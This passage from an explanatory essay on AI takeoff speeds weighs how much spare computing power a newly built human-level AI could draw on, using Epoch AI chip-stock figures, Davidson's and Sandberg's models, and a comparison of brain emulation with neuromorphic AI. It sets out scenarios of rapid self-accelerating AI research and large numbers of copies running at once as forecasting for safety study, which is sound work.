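after subtracting an error that no model can avoid. If the Transformer's curve is steeper, with an exponent β larger than α, then the factor by which it saves compute grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). Equal exponents would make the saving the same at every scale.

At 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with an early form of Transformer is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scales, multiplies the gain by 3.7. Smaller changes bring the total to about 3,360-fold. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware contributed.

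These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, and the results are sensitive to the exponents. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. A factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained.

If the finding is right, though, researchers may need large computers both to recognise how good an algorithm is and to get its full benefit. A team with small machines in 2017 could have seen the Transformer as a useful improvement without suspecting how much better it would become. Software progress would then depend on the growth of training runs, which would make a long period in which hardware improves rapidly while software stands still less likely.

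Some of the results fit Shulman and Sandberg's argument better. The move from LSTMs to Transformers, a single and rare change of design, accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers could overlook such an algorithm for years. If someone then tried it at full scale, when large computers were plentiful, the improvement could be abrupt.

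### An overhang without late software

Late software, in Shulman and Sandberg's sense, cannot occur in Davidson's model, which simulates investment and progress in AI. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that research gradually reduces that amount. Developers build human-level AI as soon as their largest training run reaches the required amount. Sandberg's account implies that they should then have hardly any spare hardware, but Davidson predicts an enormous surplus.

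The surplus arises in the same way as in the earlier example of the 10,000-chip cluster. If a training run uses C FLOP in t seconds, and one copy needs r FLOP/s, then the computers that did the training can afterwards run

N = C/(t × r)

copies. Davidson's best guesses, measured in terms of 2020 algorithms, are 10^36 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for each copy. If training takes 10^7 seconds, or about four months, the computers must deliver 10^29 FLOP/s, enough for 10^13 copies. Davidson, who makes some further assumptions, also arrives at about 10 trillion. His inputs are very uncertain, but C could be a million times smaller and there would still be 10 million copies.

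Sandberg's case for a gradual early takeoff therefore has a gap. He assumed that creating the first human-level AI would take roughly as much computing power as running it. That isn't true of a model that learns from a huge amount of data, although it would be true of a program that people wrote by hand.

Weaker AI systems may use up some of the surplus first. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post about his draft report, Davidson describes a world "swimming in runtime compute", with enough to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best models before any of them reaches human level. Developers can use it to let a model think for longer, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. In one case, OpenAI found that selecting among 100 generated solutions to mathematics problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.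 Davidson thinks such methods could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, or possibly more. If so, earlier, weaker systems would already have used part of the overhang, and the first human-level AI would cause a smaller jump.

Davidson also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In his model, takeoff is likely to be faster if human-level AI is easier to develop. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If human-level AI is easy to develop, that gap must be smaller. Developers would also begin to cross it while using a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross it quickly just by using more. When he lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median date for full automation moved from 2043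 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Much of this disagreement is about which period to measure. Davidson's takeoff starts at a fifth of cognitive tasks, while Sandberg was concerned with what happens after the first human-level AI. About that later period they partly agree. Davidson accepts that if human-level AI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, developers may be unable to run enough copies to speed up research by much, which is close to Sandberg's gradual case. (He credits Shulman with introducing many of the report's core ideas.)

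The model can't show that late software is unlikely, because it assumes that no new kinds of algorithm will appear. Davidson allows for them separately, with about a 6 per cent chance of a substantial discontinuity around human level. He defines a substantial discontinuity as a single step equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

### Would more copies speed up research?

The reason for expecting late software also weakens the claim that extra AI labour would then speed up AI research. According to Sandberg, software comes late because research has serial bottlenecks, which extra researchers can't remove. If 10,000 people working for a year can't match 1,000 people working for ten, then 10,000 copies of an AI working for a year may not match them either.

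A standard formula for parallel computing shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fraction w of a research programme consists of waiting for things that nobody can hurry, and that AI does the rest k times faster. The whole programme then speeds up by a factor of

1/(w + (1 − w)/k).

If k is 1,024 and half the time is spent waiting, research goes only about twice as fast. It goes about ten times as fast if a tenth of the time is spent waiting, and about 91 times as fast if a hundredth is.

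One reply is that operators can use an overhang to run AIs faster instead of running more of them, which suits research where each idea depends on the last. But experiments would still take time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly objects that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought. Sandberg treated the matter as open in a message reproduced in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He asks what would most limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, and lists experimentation and hardware supply among the candidates. The article claims to refute the idea that any such bottleneck would prevent an explosion.

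Davidson's model allows for duplicated effort and a shortage of compute for experiments. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AIs, without any additional equipment, would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold. He nevertheless expects software progress to become very fast. AI software was already doubling in efficiency roughly once a year through human effort alone, and human-level AIs would increase the labour for that research more than tenfold. They would also work without sleep and perhaps think much faster than people, so he suggests that the first doubling after they arrive would take a month or less. He concedes that expensive experiments or the need to repeat long training runs could slow this, but still expects superintelligence within a year.

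Experiments in AI research are mostly computations, unlike those in chemistry or medicine, so spare hardware can speed them up too. With a thousand times as many chips, researchers could test a thousand designs side by side. Full-scale training runs are the hardest experiments to speed up, because adding chips shortens a run only until the time spent passing data between them cancels the gain. Smaller trials are quicker, but they can understate how good a design is. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

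## How much computing power a new AI could draw on today

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI's estimates are detailed enough to give rough present-day values for N = fH/r, the formula for how many copies of a new AI could run.

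### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the estimates, compares chips by the maximum number of 8-bit (low-precision) operations they can perform per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, count as 2.3 million H100e. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second without skipping multiplications by zero, so 20 million H100e can perform at most about 4 × 10^22 per second.

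The database covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not gaming cards. It still counts retired chips, but the stock has grown so fast that old chips are a small part of it. Most estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Some of these chips weren't running yet, because installation takes time. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and use is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

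Chips also run well below their maximum speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that they reach 5 to 30 per cent of that speed when they generate text. At those rates, 16 million H100e sustain between 1.6 × 10^21 and 9.6 × 10^21 operations per second. A chip can't take on another job while it waits for data from its memory, so the remaining 70 to 95 per cent isn't spare capacity, and it lowers H without raising f.

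The stock tripled during 2025. Growth has since slowed a little. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If total sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the cumulative total will reach about 53 million H100e by the end of the year. In the third quarter alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with 2 million H100e of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a tenth of everything the industry had sold up to the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, which now looks attainable even if growth slows further.

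### How much one developer could divert

When a developer finishes a new AI, most of the chips it can use are ones it already controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

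OpenAI therefore had between 11 and 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute. In 2025 it used about half of its chips to serve customers and half for research, including training. If it had stopped all its research to run a new AI, f would have been between 0.05 and 0.07. It could have doubled f only by also ending service to its customers.

A developer that wanted more would have to rent it. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a few deals could in principle give one developer access to most of the stock. In one large rental deal in 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e in Memphis, and part of a second site. The contract moved about 2 per cent of the world's operating compute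 from one AI developer to another. According to Second Thoughts, xAI couldn't make use of Colossus 1 itself.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute is also growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total grew. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would hold about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. A single developer could then divert much more compute to a new AI without asking anyone. There would also be less compute left for it to rent from others, and its own growth would slow to the pace of chip production.

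### Surplus or shortage?

The hardware most likely to be idle is the 4 to 8 million H100e that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 but that weren't yet running. This figure probably overstates the idle stock, because Nvidia and other sellers may record a sale before delivering the chips. Other chips were waiting to be installed, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

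Some chips cannot be used yet for lack of buildings with power and cooling ready. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, complained that he had no such "warm shells" to plug chips into. *What if we run out of capacity*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, includes his remark and one from Intel's chief executive, who expected no relief before 2028. OpenAI's data centres draw about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100e, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 4 to 8 million H100e would need between 4 and 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York state.

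Chips that do have electrical power are in great demand. Rents per processor-hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Second Thoughts reports that the rent for H100s, a four-year-old design, had been falling but then began to rise sharply, and that AI companies were tightening limits on use or charging by the amount used. A few months after people had worried about a bubble, staff at several leading labs said they feared they had spent too little on compute, according to *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026).

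Memory is also in short supply. An analyst cited by Second Thoughts expects AI to take most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent of it in 2027. The shortage has already made laptops and phones more expensive. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply.

Computing power is currently in short supply. An overhang is still possible, because chips already in use could be diverted to a new AI, but the shortage makes diverting them more expensive. An AI that could do an expert's job would probably earn enough for its operator to outbid existing customers, but one only slightly better than its predecessors might not.

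### If investment fell

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Spending may not keep growing this fast.

If investment fell, H would keep growing for some years, but more slowly. Suppose sales in 2026 come to 33 million H100e and spending halves in 2027. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the smaller budget would still buy about 22 million H100e, raising the cumulative total from 53 million to 75 million. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing labs and assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, even during a pause. That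 is faster than Epoch AI's recent figures, and an investment slump would make the assumption badly wrong.

The effect on f would depend on why investment fell. If customers lost interest in AI, rents would drop and chips would sit idle, so a developer with much better software could rent many of them cheaply. That would be closer to Shulman and Sandberg's case than anything in today's market, because hardware would be plentiful and existing software would have disappointed its buyers. If lenders became unwilling to fund AI while customers still wanted more of it than anyone could supply, the existing chips would stay in use and remain expensive.

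### What a training cluster can run afterwards

A standard dense model uses all of its parameters (adjustable numbers) for every token. Two rules of thumb are enough to work out how many copies of such a model its training cluster can run afterwards. Generating a token takes about 2P operations, where P is the number of parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on D tokens takes about 6PD operations, because each token takes 2P to process and roughly another 4P to calculate corrections to the parameters.

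In the time the cluster spent on training, it could instead have generated

6PD / 2P = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. If D is 15 trillion and training takes 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens in that time, or about 5.8 million per second, enough to run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. These inputs are illustrative, though 10 tokens per second is a reasonable stand-in for human thought. Epoch AI assumes people think at about 380 words a minute, which it converts into 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or just over 8 per second.

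devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, did a similar calculation for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second with it, and Meta had trained it on a cluster of about 24,000. At 40 tokens per second for each copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. That is 48 million tokens per second, about eight times the rate in the 90-day example. Meta's cluster was very large for a model of that size: it could have generated 45 trillion tokens in 11 days.

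devrandom expects similar ratios for human-level AI, partly because people also learn from a great deal of data. A child who takes in 10 million bits per second, mostly through the eyes, has received about 6 × 10^15 bits by the age of twenty. If an AI could learn from much less, D would be smaller. Its developer could train it in the same time on a smaller cluster, and that cluster would run fewer copies afterwards.

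The example's estimate of 580,000 copies is too high, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once, but when a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory every time. Operators make up for this by serving many users together, but each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on.

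In the comments on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one reader argued that the private memory each copy needs would be the real limit. If a human-level AI had 100 trillion parameters and each copy's private memory were just 1 per cent of the model's size, a million copies would take about 10 million graphics processors. Another reader replied that, judging by what AI companies charge, models generate tokens only 3 to 10 times more slowly than they read them. That factor would reduce the 580,000 copies to between 58,000 and 190,000. The first reader objected that those prices are averages over many short requests, and that work with a very long context would be far less efficient.

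The reasoning tokens that many current models generate before they answer reduce the number further. Epoch AI looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. To keep up with that person, a copy would have to generate 28 to 280 tokens per second rather than 10. If generation is also slower, the cluster could run about 2,000 to 70,000 copies.

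Reinforcement learning has two opposing effects on how many copies of a model the training cluster could run. In this stage of training, the model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts it towards the ones that succeed. This computation is in addition to 6PD, so a developer that still wants to finish in 90 days needs a larger cluster. If reinforcement learning took as many operations as the rest of training, the cluster would be twice as large and could run twice as many copies. It would probably be larger still, because much of the extra work is generation, which chips do inefficiently. But developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, so each copy takes more computing power to run.

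The biggest training runs use far more compute than this example would with a model of ordinary size. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s if spread over 90 days. GPT-5 probably uses between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token. If a model with Grok 4's training compute needed as many FLOP per token as GPT-5, and the same corrections applied, its training cluster could run between about 40,000 and 8 million copies.

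### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the chips the company uses to serve customers, about 480,000 H100e in 2025. Epoch AI uses their capacity and the number of ChatGPT messages to calculate that GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person produces the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day, that would match the output of 80 million people. A second method, based on the METR tasks, gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

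These AI workers run eight hours a day, so 7 million of them equal about 2.3 million copies running around the clock. They can also do only what GPT-5 can do. Epoch AI says OpenAI couldn't replace 7 million employees with them, because people still do many things that these models couldn't do however much inference compute they had.

In the blog post *Compute as People*, Milkweed uses the prices of AI services to estimate that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that current models already solve. For such tasks, r is about half an H100. The 480,000 H100e would then do the work of 960,000 experts working around the clock, or 2.9 million working eight hours a day, which is near the bottom of the range from the METR tasks.

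Nobody knows what r would be for an AI that could do all of an expert's job. The table compares Milkweed's figure with two estimates in FLOP/s, on the assumption that each H100e sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 15 per cent of its maximum. The values of f are for an operating stock of 16 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Chips the new AI could use | f | Half an H100e per copy | 10^15 FLOP/s per copy | 10^18 FLOP/s per copy |
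|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research half | 0.05 | 1.7 million | 260,000 | 260 |
| All of OpenAI's | 0.11 | 3.5 million | 520,000 | 520 |
| Five leading developers' | 0.38 | 12 million | 1.8 million | 1,800 |
| All operating AI chips | 1 | 32 million | 4.8 million | 4,800 |

r matters much more than f, because the two estimates of r in FLOP/s differ by a factor of 1,000, while the last row has only 18 times as many chips as the first. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, OpenAI's research chips alone would be a clear overhang. At 10^18, even all of OpenAI's chips would run only a few hundred copies, fewer than the number of researchers at a leading AI company. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that r would be well below 10^15 if AI used the brain's own learning algorithms.

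The copies' value also depends on how well they work together. devrandom expects identical copies to collaborate better than people do, since a developer can teach one copy something and send the update to the rest. A reader doubted this, because specialised copies would stop being identical, and training a model for one task tends to make it slightly worse at others. Another reader replied that large training runs already merge updates from thousands of chips, and suggested that copies in the field could send their hardest cases to a central cluster, which would keep improving a shared model. That would suit copies doing similar work, but a copy that needed to be an outstanding specialist would still face the trade-off.

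### How fast the cost of a copy falls

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain a 22,000-fold improvement in how efficiently language models used training compute between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen much faster. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the decline at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Luke Emberson and David Roodman later looked at five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. They found that the cost had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, a faster fall than electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever had.

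Part of this decline comes from cheaper hardware. If chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, a 13-fold fall in cost implies roughly a tenfold fall in r. Even that may be too high, because companies can cut their profit margins and developers work hard on the skills that benchmarks test.

With r falling tenfold and H growing 2.5-fold each year, N would grow about 25-fold a year. An AI that could run as 520 copies when it first appeared could run as 13,000 copies a year later. So a human-level AI might arrive without a large overhang and still become common soon afterwards.

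People disagree about whether the price of completing a task with AI is falling, largely because they have different tasks in mind. There is strong evidence that the price of doing the same task is falling. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 in an engineer's wages would cost about $1 to $10 with GPT-5. But customers keep moving on to harder tasks and newer models. Second Thoughts quotes the writer Anton Leicht as saying that today's best abilities may be very cheap next year, but that next year's best will cost more than today's. Its author pays $200 a month to each of two AI companies and knows of engineers who spend hundreds of dollars a day.

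Another reason long tasks take so much computing power is that an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, has to consult the record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record every time, 100 steps generate 100,000 tokens but require the model to read about 5 million. In general, the amount of reading grows with the square of the number of steps. Operators can avoid most of the repeated calculation by storing intermediate results, but these take up the same scarce memory that limits the number of copies. A reader of devrandom's post calculated in 2024 that an agent using the full context of GPT-4 Turbo cost about as much per minute of useful output as a human programmer.

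### More computation per answer

Developers have increasingly improved performance by using more inference compute. A coding agent can work for hours on a single request, and engineers often run several agents at once. According to Second Thoughts, an engineer can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

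Hardware makers are responding. Epoch AI's index of inference performance accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as chip speed. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An H100e count therefore understates how quickly H is growing for running agents. But even 4.6-fold growth is far slower than the growth in use at OpenAI, which would exceed a thousandfold if it continued for a year.

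This trend could make the first human-level AI very expensive to run, particularly if it is a team of weaker models working together, which devrandom thinks is possible. If the first system to match an expert used 10,000 H100e, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run only 174 copies of it.

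## How brain emulation research could lead to brain-inspired AI

The number of copies of a new AI that existing chips could run depends partly on its design. A detailed emulation of a human brain would probably need much more computing power than an AI that borrowed only the brain's main principles. Bostrom has argued that researchers trying to build an emulation might end up with the simpler AI instead.

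### Three routes to human-level AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation with a third route, AI that programmers design from scratch, perhaps by extending current machine learning.

| Route | Hardware | Brain scanning | Understanding of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI designed from scratch** | Enough to develop and run the program | None | None |
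| **Neuromorphic AI** | Enough to run the borrowed algorithms | Helpful for research, but no complete scan | The principles that make the brain intelligent |
| **Whole brain emulation** | Enough to simulate the brain's parts in detail, so probably more | One entire brain, at a resolution of nanometres | How each kind of part behaves |

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on an expert workshop in Oxford, sets out what an emulation would require. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the scan must show details of about 5 nanometres. The computing power needed depends on how much detail the model has to include. The roadmap's estimates are 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of spikes and synapses, 10^22 if it also tracks voltages and currents within each neuron, and 10^25 if it adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals. Most of the workshop's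 experts expected the necessary level of detail to fall within this range.

The roadmap assumes that an emulation can ignore details of the brain below some level. Similarly, a programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its operations on bits, without simulating the currents in its circuits. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible.

Emulation requires little understanding of how the brain as a whole works. Suppose thinking depends on groups of neurons firing in rhythm. An accurate model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if nobody knew what it was for. But the designer of a neuromorphic AI would need to know what the rhythm was for to decide whether to copy it, replace it or leave it out.

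### Bostrom's coupling argument

*Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the reading-group guide, summarises Bostrom's case that attempts at emulation may lead to neuromorphic AI. An emulation project gathers knowledge of the brain piece by piece, and programmers could use some of that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI before anyone can complete an emulation. Neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align with human values. It would also lack the compassion and other values that an emulation would inherit from the person scanned. Promoting emulation as the safe option might therefore lead to neuromorphic AI, which would be less safe than either an emulation or AI designed from scratch.

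The first premise, that emulation work yields useful partial knowledge, is easy to accept. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed neuromorphic engineering based on partial results as one benefit of emulation research.

It is less certain that neuromorphic AI would come first. If emulation needs little understanding of the whole brain, researchers could in principle complete one without discovering the principles that neuromorphic AI requires. In a comment on a post by KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Paul Christiano described a continuum between copying the brain in detail and learning from it. As neuroscience advanced, researchers could reproduce particular human abilities or use the brain's principles in other AI, well before emulations were cheap enough to replace people. He therefore thought emulation somewhat unlikely. But if scanning and computers improved while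 neuroscience remained poor, an emulation could come first and bring a huge jump in ability. KatjaGrace compared this to picking the lock on a box of advanced technology, where partial progress with the lock yields none of the contents.

Brain-inspired AI contrasts most sharply in clarity with AI built from first principles. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learned their internal rules through training, so they already lack some of the clarity that Bostrom valued in designed AI. Some people even hope that a brain-like architecture would make AI easier to align, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

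The other part, that emulations would have human values, depends on an accurate copy. Bostrom notes that preserving someone's values might require a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker would, and that people are often not very nice anyway. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, points out that antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences all alter how people learn and feel. If an emulation's synapses changed according to slightly wrong rules, the effect might resemble long-term drug use. A crude emulation could therefore pose some of the same dangers as neuromorphic AI.

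### Eth's reply

Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI is the least safe route and sketches a J-shaped curve of expected safety against likeness to the human brain. Safety first falls as AI becomes more brain-like, because its design becomes messier. Close to a complete copy, safety rises steeply because the copy inherits human values, and it ends higher than it began. The curve is based on Eth's judgement, not on data. If minor errors can damage an emulation's values, the rise begins only when the copy is very nearly complete.

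Bostrom expected AI designed from scratch to overtake emulations eventually, which would expose people to a second dangerous transition. Eth replies that emulations of capable, ethical people would be the best team to manage it. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think a thousand times faster than people, although he concedes that the fierce competition Hanson also predicts could lead firms to neglect safety. The 2026 memo, however, estimates that on current hardware, delays in passing signals between thousands of chips would limit an emulation to about five times human speed.

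Eth proposes developing nanoscale probes, tiny sensors that could record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. Electron microscopes show structure but require dead tissue, MRI scanners can't see individual synapses, and electrodes that monitor single cells can't cover a large circuit. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, so Eth doubts that anyone could make an emulation without such probes. Neuromorphic AI probably wouldn't need them, because its designers could fill gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms. Better probes should therefore speed up emulation more than they speed up neuromorphic AI.

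The probes would also give neuromorphic AI an advantage over AI designed from scratch, which Eth considers a smaller risk. Suppose that without the probes, neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2063, and that the probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten. Emulation then arrives first, in 2053, and neuromorphic AI follows in 2055. But if emulation had been due in 2070, the probes would bring it forward only to 2060, after neuromorphic AI. If designed AI were due in 2057, the probes would have moved neuromorphic AI ahead of it into first place. The proposal works only if emulation and neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive close together, as Eth expects.

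It also assumes the probes would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, which isn't obvious, since recordings of whole circuits at work could reveal the principles that neuromorphic AI needs. There are also approaches other than probes. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed combining scans of dead brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly want to learn how structure determines activity in small animals, then infer larger brains' activity from their structure. They expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult.

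### The order of scanning, neuroscience and hardware

An emulation can't run until the last of its requirements is ready. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expresses this as

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)),

where each T is the date at which that requirement is met. He drew the uncertain quantities at random 100,000 times, including the necessary level of detail, future computer prices and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Hardware never became good enough in 20 per cent of the runs. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, and half the arrivals fell between 2053 and 2080.

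Hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of the scenarios. In those scenarios, the first emulation cost between $1 million and $1 billion to run in real time, so emulations would be rare at first. People would also have plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals.

Neuroscience came last in 35 per cent of the scenarios and scanning in 8 per cent. By then, $1 million often bought enough hardware for many emulations. In at least half of Sandberg's scenarios it bought enough for fewer than 1,000, but in the top quarter it bought enough for several billion or more, and in the top tenth for at least 10^16. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take the most extreme results. Like late AI software, a late breakthrough in neuroscience could come with little warning. If scanning came last, people might make a great many copies of the few brains they had scanned.

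Sandberg admits that these percentages mostly reflect his own guesses. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of the scenarios and hardware in only 32 per cent. Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon* objects that the model makes computing costs level off too early. Sandberg's revised paper also includes a version in which these costs keep falling.

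The 2026 memo roughly estimates that one real-time emulation on current chips would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to have enough memory for the state of 170 trillion synapses. (The author says that an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which include the detailed calculation.) At 20,000 H100s each, the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 could run 800 emulations, and all of OpenAI's chips could run 85. Each emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

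If neuroscience took another 20 years and chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, the price would fall about 190-fold, to $210 an hour. That is close to the memo's assumed rate of $200 an hour for a senior professional. The calculation holds only if memory becomes cheaper as fast as processing does.

The coupling argument matters for the size of an overhang as well as for safety. The 16 million H100e that could run 800 emulations could instead run 4.8 million copies of a neuromorphic AI that needed 10^15 FLOP/s. Bostrom suggests that emulations might bring a slower takeoff because their less efficient software would leave less of an overhang.

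### What emulation projects have achieved

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in five species. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons.

| Species | Connectome | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roundworm** (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete ones | About half the nervous system | Basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| **Zebrafish larva** | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80 per cent of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
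| **Fruit fly** | Complete brains of both sexes | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict circuit activity in feeding and grooming |
| **Mouse** | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1 per cent of the brain | Detailed circuits in parts of the cortex |
| **Human** | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with only 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients | Brain-sized networks of simplified neurons |

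The fly models show that a connectome can predict some of what a brain does, but no model in the review does well on every test of an emulation. Research on the worm suggests that getting a connectome isn't the main obstacle. Researchers published the first worm connectome in 1986, yet the most advanced worm simulation in 2026, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but can't learn, because the strengths of its connections never change.

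The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image a whole mouse brain and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of its neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer AI methods have reduced the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre samples.

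Existing hardware could run a simple model of a mouse brain. The model would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single recent graphics processor can deliver, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven such processors. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data on how neurons behave a more basic problem, especially the shortage of measurements of structure and activity in the same animal. To learn how a synapse changes, researchers need to examine it at least twice, but the methods that show it clearly enough destroy the tissue. Emulation of small brains is therefore limited more by neuroscience than by hardware. Human brain emulation also lacks affordable hardware and a practical way to scan the brain.

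The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. The 2026 memo estimates that human-level AI will arrive sooner, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. If both estimates are right, AI designed from scratch would come first, unless emulation research produced a usable neuromorphic AI in the meantime.

### Influence on leading AI systems

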